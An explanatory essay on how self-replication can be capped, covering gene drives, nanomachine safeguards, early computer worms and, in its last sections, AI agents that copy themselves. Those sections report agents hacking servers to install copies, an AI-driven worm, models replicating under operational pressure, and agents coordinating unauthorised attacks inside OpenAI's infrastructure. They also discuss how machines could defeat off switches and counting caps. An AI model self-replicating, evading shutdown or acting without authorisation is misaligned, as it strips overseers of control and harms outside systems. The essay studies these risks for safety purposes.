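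In a computer model by Noble and colleagues, five populations arranged in a row exchanged 1% of their members with each neighbour in every generation. A three-element daisy-chain drive released in the first population reached nearly all of it. The trait peaked at a frequency of about 80% in the second population and 20% in the third, and was negligible in the other two. An ordinary drive took over all five. The daisy-chain drive therefore stopped only after spreading beyond the population where it was released. Noble and colleagues say that a daisy chain alone cannot keep engineered genes from crossing political boundaries.

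The chain could also fail as a counter if a stretch of DNA moved from an upstream element to a downstream one. The chain could then close into a loop, which the researchers call a "daisy necklace", and the drive would sustain itself. This is most likely when the elements contain similar sequences, so the team tested dozens of variants of CRISPR's guide molecules in human cells. They found 15 that worked well and differed enough from one another, sufficient for chains of up to five elements. They left testing the stability of such chains in large animal populations to later studies.

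Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Daisy-chain gene drives*, found that the design can also fail by stopping too early. They modelled drives that sometimes fail to cut or that leave behind mutations which resist cutting. These faults separate the elements from one another, and the drive fades early. An ordinary drive that fails to cut can still cut in the next generation, but a daisy chain loses links in the meantime. For their main comparison, they simulated releasing daisy-chain males at 100 times the frequency of males with the ordinary drive. They also found that small errors in estimating a drive's efficiency could make it spread much less or much more than planned.

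Placing the elements close together on one chromosome would keep them from separating, but Verkuijl and colleagues warn that the elements might then start to drive themselves. In one version of the design, an unrelated drive in the same population could supply the missing cutting enzyme, and the element that was meant to be limited would spread with it.

At the time, Verkuijl and colleagues knew of no published test of a daisy-chain drive over several generations. Guo, Chen and Champer (2025), in *Experimental demonstration of daisy chain gene drive*, have since built two in fruit flies. One was meant to spread a trait, and the other to shrink the population by disrupting a gene that females need for fertility. Both worked with moderate efficiency in individual crosses but failed to spread in caged populations, because they harmed the flies more than expected. *A self-eliminating allelic-drive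 reverses insecticide resistance in Drosophila* reports a more successful drive of a different kind, which restored the flies' susceptibility to insecticide and then vanished from the population.

We can learn little about rare escapes from the cage experiments, because a drive that hardly spreads has few chances to form a necklace. A test of Ellery's counter would have a similar problem of scale. To show with 95% confidence that a counter fails less than once in a million copyings, engineers would need to observe about three million copyings without a failure, nearly twice as many as one complete family of 1.59 million machines provides. They could run many smaller families in a sealed laboratory, but would have to keep each one contained in case its counter failed.

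Limits on spread also cost money. According to *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito*, a growing number of self-limiting methods of genetic control are approved or in field use, while nobody has yet used a self-sustaining one outside the laboratory. The self-limiting methods require rearing huge numbers of mosquitoes and releasing them repeatedly, which is impractical across much of rural Africa. An owner of machines with counters would likewise have to keep buying new ones, and would save money by getting around the limit.

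### First machines and missing counters

A counter limits how many descendants one machine can have, but not how many first machines people make. A thousand machines with 13-cell tails can become 1.59 billion, and a factory that makes a thousand more each week adds up to another 1.59 billion with each week's output. A regulator who relied on counters would therefore have to cap the production of full-length tails. This would be easier than counting every machine in the field if only a few factories could make the tails. Anyone who could fit a used machine with a new tail would count as another factory.

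The tail limits how many machines a family can ever build, including those that have since broken down, whereas a cap limits only how many are in operation, so an owner may replace one that wears out. Once the tails run out, the population can only shrink, and an owner who wants to keep a million machines running must regularly start new families. Several families may then be growing at once, and their combined total could exceed the cap even if every counter works perfectly.

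These measures do not restrain a builder who wants to break the cap. A replicator is simpler to build without the tail and the offspring counter, and error correction would then preserve the unlimited design as faithfully as it would have preserved the limited one.

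## Making replication depend on a supplied part, fuel or signal

A generation counter sits inside the machine it limits, so a fault or a dishonest owner can change it. A controller can instead ration something that every copy needs. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that carries both the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. A designer can therefore prevent independent copying by leaving out either a necessary part (the "vitamin" design) or the instructions (the broadcast design). A controller who supplies the power can also stop machines that already exist.

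### An ingredient absent from nature

A replicator's vitamin is a part that it cannot make and must receive from outside before it can finish a copy. Freitas and Merkle designed a microscopic assembler with 203,908,873 atoms, all but 60 of which are carbon or hydrogen. The remaining 30 silicon and 30 tin atoms are in the tips of its tools and arrive as special molecules in the feedstock.

If every copy needs the same amount of the vitamin, then

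number of copies = vitamin supplied ÷ vitamin in each copy

A fixed stock of a supplied part, or "vitamin", limits how many machines anyone can ever build, unless owners can recover the vitamin from old ones. If they can, the stock caps how many machines can exist at once. If there is enough for 10,000 machines and all of it is in use, an owner has to take one apart before adding another.

When the controller stops the supply, copying ends as soon as stocks run out, but finished machines keep working. Those stocks could be very hard to find. On the atom counts above, one gram of tin is enough for about 1.7 × 10^20 assemblers, with a total weight of some 660 kilograms. A thief with a milligram could build more than half a kilogram of them. To let inspectors track the vitamin, a designer would have to make it bulky or require much more of it in each machine.

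Tin and silicon occur in nature, so the safeguard works only if the assembler cannot turn ordinary tin or silicon into the molecules it needs. It also depends on nobody redesigning the tools. Freitas and Merkle mention a later proposal to use germanium instead of both elements, so a vitamin that one version needs may be useless for controlling the next.

RepRap, a project to build 3D printers that make many of their own parts, borrowed the word "vitamin" for the parts they cannot make. RepRap's *Category:Vitamin* lists motors, electronic chips, power supplies, wiring, grease and bolts, and notes that a design change could reduce the number of bolts. The printers can't replicate without vitamins, but this doesn't cap their number, because a vitamin gives control only if one body controls every source of it, and many companies sell these parts to anyone.

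The missing ingredient can also be human labour. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, suggests that a person could carry parts between machines or fit a fuse in each finished robot to start it. If one worker fits a fuse every minute, an eight-hour shift adds 480 robots no matter how many are building others, so growth becomes linear. This limit fails if someone automates the last step, which may be easy. The NASA team of 1980 gave a robot that only has to insert a fuse in another robot as its example of trivially simple reproduction.

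Sitaker also describes two types of machine, each able to build the other type but not its own. If a controller keeps the types apart, either can produce goods or machines of the other type without exponential growth. Exponential growth becomes possible once someone brings both types together with both construction programs and the materials they need.

### Instructions that the machine never stores

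In von Neumann's design, and in the replicators that Drexler and the NASA team first proposed, each machine carries a complete plan of itself. Ralph Merkle, Freitas's co-author, proposed moving the plan out of the machine and into a central computer. In this broadcast architecture, the computer sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each step as it arrives. A typical instruction might tell a constructor to move its arm one nanometre to the left. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot work without the computer.

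The controller can use the signal to stop construction immediately at any point, but the signal does not directly set the number of machines. If every constructor in range receives a full set of instructions and has enough material, the population doubles, so 20 full broadcasts turn one constructor into more than a million. To stop at a chosen number, the controller has to know how many constructors are receiving the signal, limit their material, or give each an address so that only some respond. Stray constructors in the tank would also make copies.

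Someone could also record the broadcast and play it to other machines. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, reports that Merkle's assembler would take 28 hours to put together a billion atoms, with instructions arriving as pressure pulses at 10 megahertz. That is about 10^12 pulses. At one bit per pulse, a recording would fill about 126 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. But the recording would hold about 1,000 bits for every atom in the machine, so a constructor of that size could not carry it without heavy compression, which might be possible because much of the machine would be repetitive.

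Sitaker suggests that self-replication may lead to machines too small to hold even hundreds of thousands of bits, so keeping the plan outside the machine would save space. He grants that this reason might seem quaint now that a cheap computer can have a gigabyte of memory. In larger machines, safety would be the only reason to leave the plan out, and a later designer could put it back.

Living cells use a similar arrangement, according to Freitas and Merkle. The nucleus holds the plans and sends out messenger molecules, which up to ten million ribosomes use to build proteins. Dyson noted in comments on the Foresight Guidelines that cells constantly have to fight off viruses that hijack their machinery. A rival transmitter could likewise hijack a constructor that carries out any well-formed instruction. Encryption could keep out a rival without the key, but every constructor would need a way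 to recognise genuine messages.

### Power and permission

In Merkle's early design, sound carried only instructions, and the constructors drew their energy from fuel in the surrounding liquid. In Freitas and Merkle's later assembler, pressure pulses of between one and three atmospheres move a tiny piston 15 nanometres, which supplies both instructions and mechanical power. Switching off the sound therefore stops finished machines as well as unfinished ones.

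A central power supply limits the number of machines in operation:

machines running = power supplied ÷ power each machine needs

One kilowatt can run 10^14 machines that use ten picowatts each. If a new design needs only half the power, the same supply runs twice as many, so the controller would need to know each model's consumption. Machines that store energy would keep running for a while after a power cut, and those that can collect sunlight or burn fuel from their surroundings would not need the controller's power.

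A remote shutdown can work by command or by permission. With a stop command, the machines run until they receive a signal, so a broken receiver or a jammed channel leaves them running. If they need a new permission every hour, the same faults stop them. The permission system fails more safely, but someone with a jammer could shut down every machine in an area. Owners would also lose money whenever the transmitter failed, which would give them a reason to bypass the system.

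A controller can also cap the number of machines by issuing permissions. For example, 10,000 expiring licences, each tied to one machine, allow 10,000 machines to run. A replicator that copies itself exactly would also copy its licence. The controller could detect the duplicate licence if both machines had to report in, but neither would report if someone had removed the licence check.

### What the Foresight Guidelines asked for

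The Foresight Guidelines combined these ideas with record-keeping. They came out of a workshop that the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Version 3.7, which the Foresight Institute released for open review in June 2000, bans free-living replicators. It suggests backing up this ban with built-in safeguards that make devices depend on a single artificial fuel or vitamin, or on broadcast transmissions. It also proposes running control signals throughout a device so that a broken-off piece cannot work by itself.

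Under the code, replicating systems should be traceable and generate audit trails. If each copying event produced a record of the parent, the offspring and the date, an inspector could reconstruct a family tree and count its members. The one-sentence guideline on audit trails does not specify who should keep or check the records. The tree would also be incomplete if a machine did not record some of its copies.

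Another suggested safeguard is a termination date, and its effect depends on whether offspring inherit the date or get a new one. Suppose a machine has 30 days left and the population doubles every day. If all its descendants inherit the same calendar date, they all stop on that date, when there are about a billion of them. If each new machine instead runs for 30 days from its own assembly, the population never dies out and grows almost as fast as it would without termination dates.

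The code was not legally binding. In June 2000 the nanotechnology company Zyvex, which employed both Freitas and Merkle, became its first corporate supporter. According to Freitas and Merkle, the company's head, James Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies to require grant recipients to pledge to follow it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had similarly bound the laboratories it funded to its rules on recombinant DNA. The Foresight Guidelines proposed insurance discounts for developers who certified that they complied, and proposed making access to the most advanced technology depend on a willingness to self-regulate.

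The code came closest to influencing law in 2003. Foresight's president testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and the code helped shape the wording of a bill that the House passed on 7 May. The bill called for a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards on self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and encryption. The version that became law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

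Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports that a General Dynamics study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts checked its self-replicating designs against the guidelines. By version 4, the guidelines had become scorecards on which people rated their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein's 2006 draft still described legal enforcement as a future possibility, perhaps with certified laboratories and random inspections. It also acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls.

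### Moving control to the factory

In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued for manufacturing without self-replicating machines. They proposed systems of fixed nanoscale machines that could not move about, live off natural resources or mutate gradually. They wrote that someone could still build a free-living replicator, but that it would be very difficult, there would be little incentive to do it, and nobody should be allowed to. They considered weapons made in nanofactories a more serious problem.

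Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list from Phoenix's organisation of what "grey goo" would need in one small package: mobility, a protective shell, a complete set of plans and a computer to read them, a way to break down random chemicals, and a way to build with the results. A nanofactory's tiny fabricators have only the last of these and would be inert outside it. The organisation concluded that molecular manufacturing poses no risk of creating grey goo by accident. That is a strong claim about machines nobody has built, but it is hard to see how a fault could give a fixed fabricator the other four abilities. Freitas accepts that someone could still build free-living replicators on purpose, so he would keep his proposed ban on them while allowing and regulating safer systems.

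Nanofactories would also be much easier to count than loose nanobots. Phoenix's design is a box just under a metre long and wide and about 40 centimetres deep. It weighs roughly 9.4 kilograms and produces about four kilograms of goods per production cycle. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed that people use only centrally controlled factories of this kind, which they thought would pose no inherent danger.

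But a nanofactory that can make another still has a doubling time. Phoenix estimated that his could duplicate itself in three or four production cycles. He thought three hours was a plausible length for each cycle, "though not defensible", because nobody had designed the fabricator in detail. The uncertainty matters a great deal. The table assumes four cycles per duplication and starts with one factory.

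| Production cycle | Time to duplicate | Factories after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 4.7 days | 4 |
| 3 hours | 12 hours | about 1 million |
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2^240, if materials were unlimited |

Merkle's assembler has the longest of these cycles. It is slow because it has to receive instructions as sound through a liquid. Phoenix got his three-hour figure by dropping that requirement and using Merkle's estimate that the mechanism itself could run ten times faster. Manufacturers would therefore have a commercial reason to abandon the acoustic broadcast, although a nanofactory can still take its instructions from a central computer.

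A million nanofactories would weigh almost 10,000 tonnes and fill about half a million cubic metres. They would need buildings, power connections and feedstock deliveries, all of which inspectors could look for. The factories cannot spread by themselves, so they would multiply only if their owner intended it. Moving control to nanofactories therefore greatly reduces the danger of accidents, but an owner attempting a breakout could still multiply them within days. A regulator could require software that prevents each factory from building another without a licence, provided that owners could not replace the software.

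Deciding which factories to count is also difficult. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares a nanofactory that makes tiny building blocks from acetylene with a simpler one that only joins ready-made blocks. The simpler machine does perhaps a tenth of the work, but it could copy itself because it could be built entirely from blocks. The block-making machine would need perhaps 100 times as much mechanism to copy itself. Yet it would be far more useful to a government that wanted to develop the whole technology, and it can also build the simpler machine.

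The ability to replicate determines how fast a stock of machines can grow and how much time others have to respond, so the post goes too far in concluding that self-replication is essentially worthless as a measure of risk. But its example does show that a cap on self-copying machines could miss the machine that matters most. Blocks are a "vitamin" for the simpler machine, meaning a part it needs but cannot make, so a regulator could control it by capping the factories that make blocks.

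### Escape rates in engineered microbes

Most of the evidence on how often a built-in dependence fails comes from engineered bacteria. Freitas and Merkle describe a bacterium designed to deliver treatment in the gut. Its makers removed the gene it needs to produce thymidine, a component of DNA. It can live in the gut, which supplies thymidine, but dies within 72 hours outside. The dependence therefore controls where the bacteria live but not how many there are. To control their number as well, a designer needs to make them depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature.

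In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids* (2015), Rovner and colleagues described strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that need an artificial amino acid to survive. They started with a strain in which researchers had freed one of the three-letter "stop" signals in its genes for a new purpose. They made that signal stand for the artificial amino acid and inserted it into essential genes. Without the amino acid, the cell cannot complete the proteins it needs to live. They cultured about 10^11 cells of their best strains without it, for 7 days on plates or 20 days in liquid, and detected none that had escaped the dependence.

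If none of 10^11 cells escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3 × 10^−11, at 95% confidence. That upper bound is over 300 times lower than the benchmark in the NIH guidelines, which call for an escape rate below one in 10^8 under specified test conditions for systems with a higher grade of biological containment. The NIH benchmark covers both the survival of cells and the transfer of engineered DNA to other organisms. It applies to particular combinations of host and DNA carrier and is not a general legal limit on engineered microbes.

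A cell with a kill switch carries a gene that can kill it, and a chemical or a temperature determines whether that gene is active. A mutation that disables the gene is enough to break the switch, whereas a cell that depends on a supplied nutrient has to gain a new ability to survive without it. Natural selection also favours cells with broken switches, especially if a working switch slows growth. In *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (2022), Rottinghaus and colleagues countered this with redundant parts and with a closely related strain that competed with any escaped cells. Their switches killed bacteria efficiently in the guts of mice.

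The expected number of escapes is the escape rate multiplied by the population. The largest population in this table, 10^16, is the number of nanobots in ten kilograms, the limit per person under Freitas's heat budget.

| Escape rate | 10^8 machines | 10^12 machines | 10^16 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^6 | 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10^8 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in 10^12 | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 |
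| 1 in 10^16 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

At the NIH benchmark, one person's allowance would produce 100 million escapes. At 3 × 10^−11, the highest rate consistent with the 2015 result, it would still produce 300,000. A litre of dense bacterial culture contains about 10^12 cells, so escapes at these rates are a concern for existing organisms too.

Reducing the number of escapes from 10,000 to one delays growth by only about 13 doublings. That is about 13 days if the population doubles daily, and less than four hours at Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds per doubling. The gain is much larger when the expected number of escapes falls well below one, because then there is probably no escape at all.

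Adding a second dependence should help a great deal. If each of the two fails once in 10^8 machines, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10^16. But while the controller is supplying both ingredients, a machine that has lost one dependence can still copy itself, and its descendants may later lose the other. A controller could catch this by regularly withholding one ingredient from a sample of machines and checking whether any still replicate.

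Machines might have lower escape rates than bacteria. A bacterium usually survives a small mutation, while Freitas and Merkle want replicators that any change to the blueprint would disable. Large machines would also need far fewer copies. Sitaker estimates that replicators hundreds of millimetres across would have about a quadrillionth as many opportunities for runaway growth as cell-sized ones. All of these rates describe accidents, so they are little help in estimating how long a builder would need to remove the dependence on purpose.

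### Could a machine find its own off switch?

The NASA team of 1980 also raised the question of "unpluggability", or whether people could always turn off a self-replicating machine. Being able to replicate does not by itself enable a machine to stop people from turning it off. In von Neumann's early model, a machine picks parts out of a "sea" of components, checks each against its instructions and joins them. Freitas and Gilbreath note that it does so without really understanding what it is doing. Such a machine would copy its off switch along with its other parts.

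To defeat the switch, a machine would have to inspect itself or read its own plans, and work out which part or signal stops it. It would have to alter that part or build a copy without it. If the controller works by withholding power or an ingredient, the machine would also need another source. It would have to do all this before anyone noticed and intervened.

But a useful factory might have several of these abilities for ordinary reasons. Freitas and Gilbreath thought that general methods of inspection and repair could be vital to a working replicator. A universal constructor, in von Neumann's sense, can build any machine that its parts allow, which would include a version of itself without a switch. Even without a drive to survive, a factory whose software treated every loss of power as a fault to repair might route around the controller's cutoff as it would around a broken cable.

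This is conjecture, since nobody has built a self-replicating factory to test which abilities would be enough or how likely they are to occur together. The argument favours broadcast constructors over factories that can diagnose and redesign themselves, because a broadcast constructor has no plans to read and no computer to analyse them with, so it could not begin the search. Whoever controls a factory that could begin it would be safer keeping the design software and the power switch where the factory's machines cannot reach them.

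## What computer worms and AI agents show about limiting copies

Software is the only artificial replicator that people have already tried to limit by number. Limits built into two early programs, one in a research laboratory around 1980 and the other on the Internet in 1988, both failed. AI agents can now copy themselves in tests, and a cap on their number would face some of the same problems.

### The Xerox worm

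At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, more than 100 computers shared a network, and many stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe software they wrote to use these idle machines. Each "worm" ran on several computers at once, with one "segment" on each. In the simplest version, every segment carried a number that stated how many machines the whole worm should occupy. The worm kept to this number as follows:

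1. Each segment regularly sent its status to all the others.
2. If a segment stayed silent for too long, the others presumed it dead and removed it from their lists.
3. They gave one machine the job of finding a replacement.
4. That machine asked other computers, one after another, whether they were idle, and sent a copy of the worm to the first idle one.

One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. In the morning they found dozens of computers crashed. If they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. Their best guess was that a copy of the program had become corrupted in transit and could not start properly on a new machine. The worm therefore remained short of segments and kept trying other computers, some of them in locked rooms. The researchers had prepared an emergency stop, a separate program that sent a halt command to every worm over the network.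 All the worms stopped, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

If the guess is right, the worm may never have exceeded its number, which covered only working segments. It had too few of those, and each failed copy disabled a computer without adding to the total. A cap on machines "in operation" has the same gap, because it doesn't limit how many broken copies a replicator leaves behind. Ellery's generation counter would do better in this case. His machine shortens its tail before it builds anything, so a failed copy still uses up part of the allowance.

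Broken connections could also make a worm grow. If someone disconnects the cable between a worm's only two segments, each segment treats the other as lost and adds a replacement, so there are four segments when the connection returns. More generally, if a fault splits a worm of n segments into k groups, each group can grow back to n segments, for a total of k × n.

Any population that counts itself by exchanging messages can grow too large when messages are lost, because a missing message looks the same as a missing machine. Shoch and Hupp's remedy was to have a segment shut itself down if it kept having trouble receiving reports, so that a communication fault would tend to leave too few segments instead of too many. They also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After the test period the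 worms ran flawlessly, one of them for over a month.

The researchers had unusually favourable conditions. They had written the worms themselves and could monitor the whole local network. A computer also had to accept a request before it would load a worm.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet. It broke into two common types of computer and spread to thousands of machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) puts the number of computers then using the Internet's protocols at more than 60,000. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reconstructs the worm's workings from decompiled code and describes a mechanism for thinning out surplus copies.

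Each new copy of the Morris worm checked whether another was already running on the same machine. If so, the two exchanged random numbers, and the sum determined which one would quit. But one new copy in seven skipped the check and took no part in later ones, so it stayed until someone removed it. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Morris added this exception because he feared that administrators would program their computers to report falsely that they already had a copy. eWeek describes the exception differently, as the worm copying itself every seventh time a machine reported an existing copy.

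According to Spafford, if n copies arrive at one machine, an average of n/7 become permanent. The rest eliminate one another until one is left.

| Copies that arrive | Chance of at least one permanent copy | Average number left after the surplus quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1 |
| 7 | 66% | 2 |
| 70 | over 99.9% | 11 |
| 700 | almost certain | 101 |

The court-document version gives almost the same result, about ten copies after 70 attacks. Without the exception or any errors, each row would end with a single copy.

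The exception also allowed exponential growth. Suppose every machine on a network already has a copy, and each copy sends one more to another machine every hour. With no check, the population would double hourly. If one new copy in seven is permanent, the population grows by a seventh each hour and doubles in a little over five hours. Changing the exception to one in a thousand would lengthen the doubling time to about 29 days, and any other fixed fraction would likewise slow the growth without capping it.

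The worm had other faults that added to the load. A copy that lost the exchange spent considerable time guessing passwords before it quit. An error during the exchange made a copy permanent. After 12 hours, a copy cleared its record of infected machines and could attack them again. Machines slowed down as copies accumulated, and some failed completely.

Morris's reason for the exception applies to replicators in general. If machines stop copying themselves when they detect enough others, anyone who can imitate those others can stop the copying. The crowding response on the NASA team's list would let a defender stop a population from reproducing by imitating extra machines. That would be useful in an emergency, but it gives an owner with enemies a reason to weaken the limit. Morris's copies did test whether the program they had contacted was a genuine worm, but the code contained everything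 needed to pass the test, and people at Berkeley and MIT had captured the code by the end of the first night.

Nobody could send the Morris worm a stop message. A group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt its spread by 5 a.m., and Purdue University had found a simpler method by about 7 p.m. Some sites had disconnected from the Internet to protect themselves, which slowed the distribution of instructions for stopping the worm.

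### Can AI agents copy themselves?

To copy itself, an AI agent must transfer its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software that lets the model use tools. It also needs a computer powerful enough to run them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a benchmark called RepliBench that divides this task into separate skills, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute thought models were unlikely to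 succeed in real conditions at that point, and it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

An AI agent can score high on separate skills and still have a low chance of completing the whole task. If replication takes four steps and each independently succeeds 60% of the time, all four succeed only 13% of the time.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and cannot transfer their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a model that anyone can download. The table excludes runs in which the agent refused the task.

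| Agent | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Some models often refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in 15% of all attempts. Refusals offer little protection when a model can be downloaded, because its user can train them away.

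The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to an agent in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. In repeated laboratory tests with the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third.

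In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations. Earlier worms each relied on a fixed set of weaknesses, so patches could stop them. This worm worked out a new attack for each machine, including some that used weaknesses made public only after its model's training had ended. The researchers built in containment, left out features that would hide the worm, and withheld details of its design.

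The conditions in these tests were much easier than real ones. Air and colleagues supplied the target's address and used servers with one simple weakness, no defences and suitable chips. They think finding exploitable servers with such chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared two earlier studies, including the RepliBench paper, and found that their results conflicted. It noted that neither showed sustained replication without human help across a realistic series of obstacles. The 2026 experiments connect more of the steps, but the obstacles are still artificial.

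A simple model shows how much the obstacles matter. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe a population of agents that each try to add more. When the agents work independently, the population changes during each round of attempts by the fraction

growth = (agents added per success × chance of success) − fraction of agents lost

Suppose each agent makes one attempt an hour, 6% of attempts succeed and each success adds one agent. Suppose also that defenders remove half the agents every ten days, the typical time a company takes to detect an intrusion, according to a figure that Air and colleagues cite. Losses are then about 0.3% an hour, and the population doubles every 12 hours. But if only one attempt in a hundred reaches a server as vulnerable as those in the test, the chance of success falls to 0.06% and the population shrinks. The population stays level when about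 one attempt in twenty reaches such a server. Nobody has measured the real proportion.

All of these tests measured whether agents could copy themselves when instructed to. Evidence on whether they would do so without being told is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and came under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which agents must keep a service available while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. Like the Xerox worm, an agent in this situation might add copies because it has a target to maintain and some of its machines have disappeared. Its operator could reduce the risk by also setting a maximum number of copies and having separate software enforce it.

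### Counting copies of an AI agent

A company that hosts AI agents is well placed to count them. It knows which accounts are active and which programs are running on its servers, and it can refuse to start another agent once a customer reaches a limit. But the count depends on what the company treats as one agent.

Crawley and Tanaka count active systems that can help add more systems, and exclude copied files that nobody is running. They count a controller and its internal subagents as one unit if they act as one system. This makes sense for studying growth, but if a regulator used the same definition for a cap, an owner might place 10,000 subagents under one controller and declare a single agent. OpenAI recently ran about that many agents at once on a mathematical problem. Counting every subagent separately would prevent such underreporting, but would encourage owners to merge subagents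 or run each one faster.

Guan and colleagues' worm installed a language model on each infected machine that had a suitable chip. Infected machines without such a chip sent their queries to one that had it. An inspector would therefore get a higher total by counting infected machines than by counting running models. The number of infected machines matters more for stopping the spread, because the worm can attack other machines from each of them.

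Hosting companies can also attribute agents to the wrong owner. Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could use stolen access keys to run more agents. The company would see the new agents but count them under the key owner's account. A sudden rise in that customer's use might reveal the theft.

The larger gap is in models that people run on their own computers. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run it without telling its maker. Guan and colleagues therefore conclude that a company's controls, such as refusing or rate-limiting requests, are irrelevant to their worm. Download records don't give a reliable count of copies either, because a user can download the weights once and copy them any number of times.

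A cap that covered only hosted models would become ineffective for a given level of ability as downloadable models reached that level. Using external data from 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models lag behind hosted ones by four to eight months. Regulators could try to lengthen this lag by restricting the release of weights, but that would not remove weights already in circulation.

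### Counting chips instead

A copy of an AI model costs almost nothing to make, but it cannot run without a chip. For an AI agent, the chip is a "vitamin", a part that it needs and cannot make. The number of models that can run at once is at most

running models = available chips ÷ chips needed for each model

Chips are better suited to a cap than software because they do not copy themselves, so their number grows only as fast as factories make them. Regulators could require manufacturers to register each advanced chip and report its buyer, and inspectors could then check the chips in a data centre against the register. Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and power demand.

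It is hard to calculate how many copies a stock of chips could run, because the number of chips needed for a model of given ability keeps falling. In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B needed two advanced chips and succeeded in 19% of runs, while the newer Qwen3.6-27B needed one chip of an older type and succeeded in 33%. A stock of 10,000 suitable chips would run 5,000 copies of the first model or 10,000 of the second. A regulator who wanted to keep the number of copies constant would have to halve the number of chips.

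One running model can also serve many agents at once, so the formula is a better guide to how much work the agents can do in total than to how many there are. For many purposes, total work may be the more useful thing to limit, since an owner gains nothing by relabelling ten agents as one.

Small models are a more serious problem. Air and colleagues write that the two smallest models to complete their test are small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card. Such cards are in ordinary homes and offices, and a register of data-centre chips would miss them. A cap based on hardware could therefore restrain the largest models for some time but offer little control over those that can run on a home computer.

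A register of chips also doesn't show who is using them. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run on other people's machines, so it could take over every suitable chip on a network without changing the number on the register. To detect this, someone would have to check what the chips were doing. Companies would have commercial reasons to refuse to let outsiders check, and governments would have military ones. A cap on the total number of chips would still limit how many models such a worm could run, but the worm could use every chip within its reach.

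### Supervising a large population

An incident in July 2026 shows that knowing the number of agents is not enough to control them. According to Crawley and Tanaka, agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure. They used it to share weaknesses they had found and to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

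A cap set at the number of agents already running would not have prevented this, because the agents recruited existing ones and did not need to start more. The connections between the agents changed, and a count does not record connections. Similarly, linking the software of two drone fleets makes them one swarm without changing the number of drones.

Crawley and Tanaka argue that the size of a cooperating group can matter even if no agent in it becomes more capable. In their model, the agents pool their work in a joint attempt to add more agents, and a larger group has a better chance of success. With some simplification, the chance for a group of N agents is

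chance for N agents = 1 − (1 − chance for one agent) × N^(−s)

where s measures how much cooperation helps. Suppose that the group loses 10% of its members during each attempt and that a success adds one new agent for every existing one. The group then grows only if its chance of success is above 10%. If one agent alone would succeed 5% of the time and s is 0.01, the chance reaches 10% at about 223 agents. A smaller group would tend to die out and a larger one would tend to grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after a biologist who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

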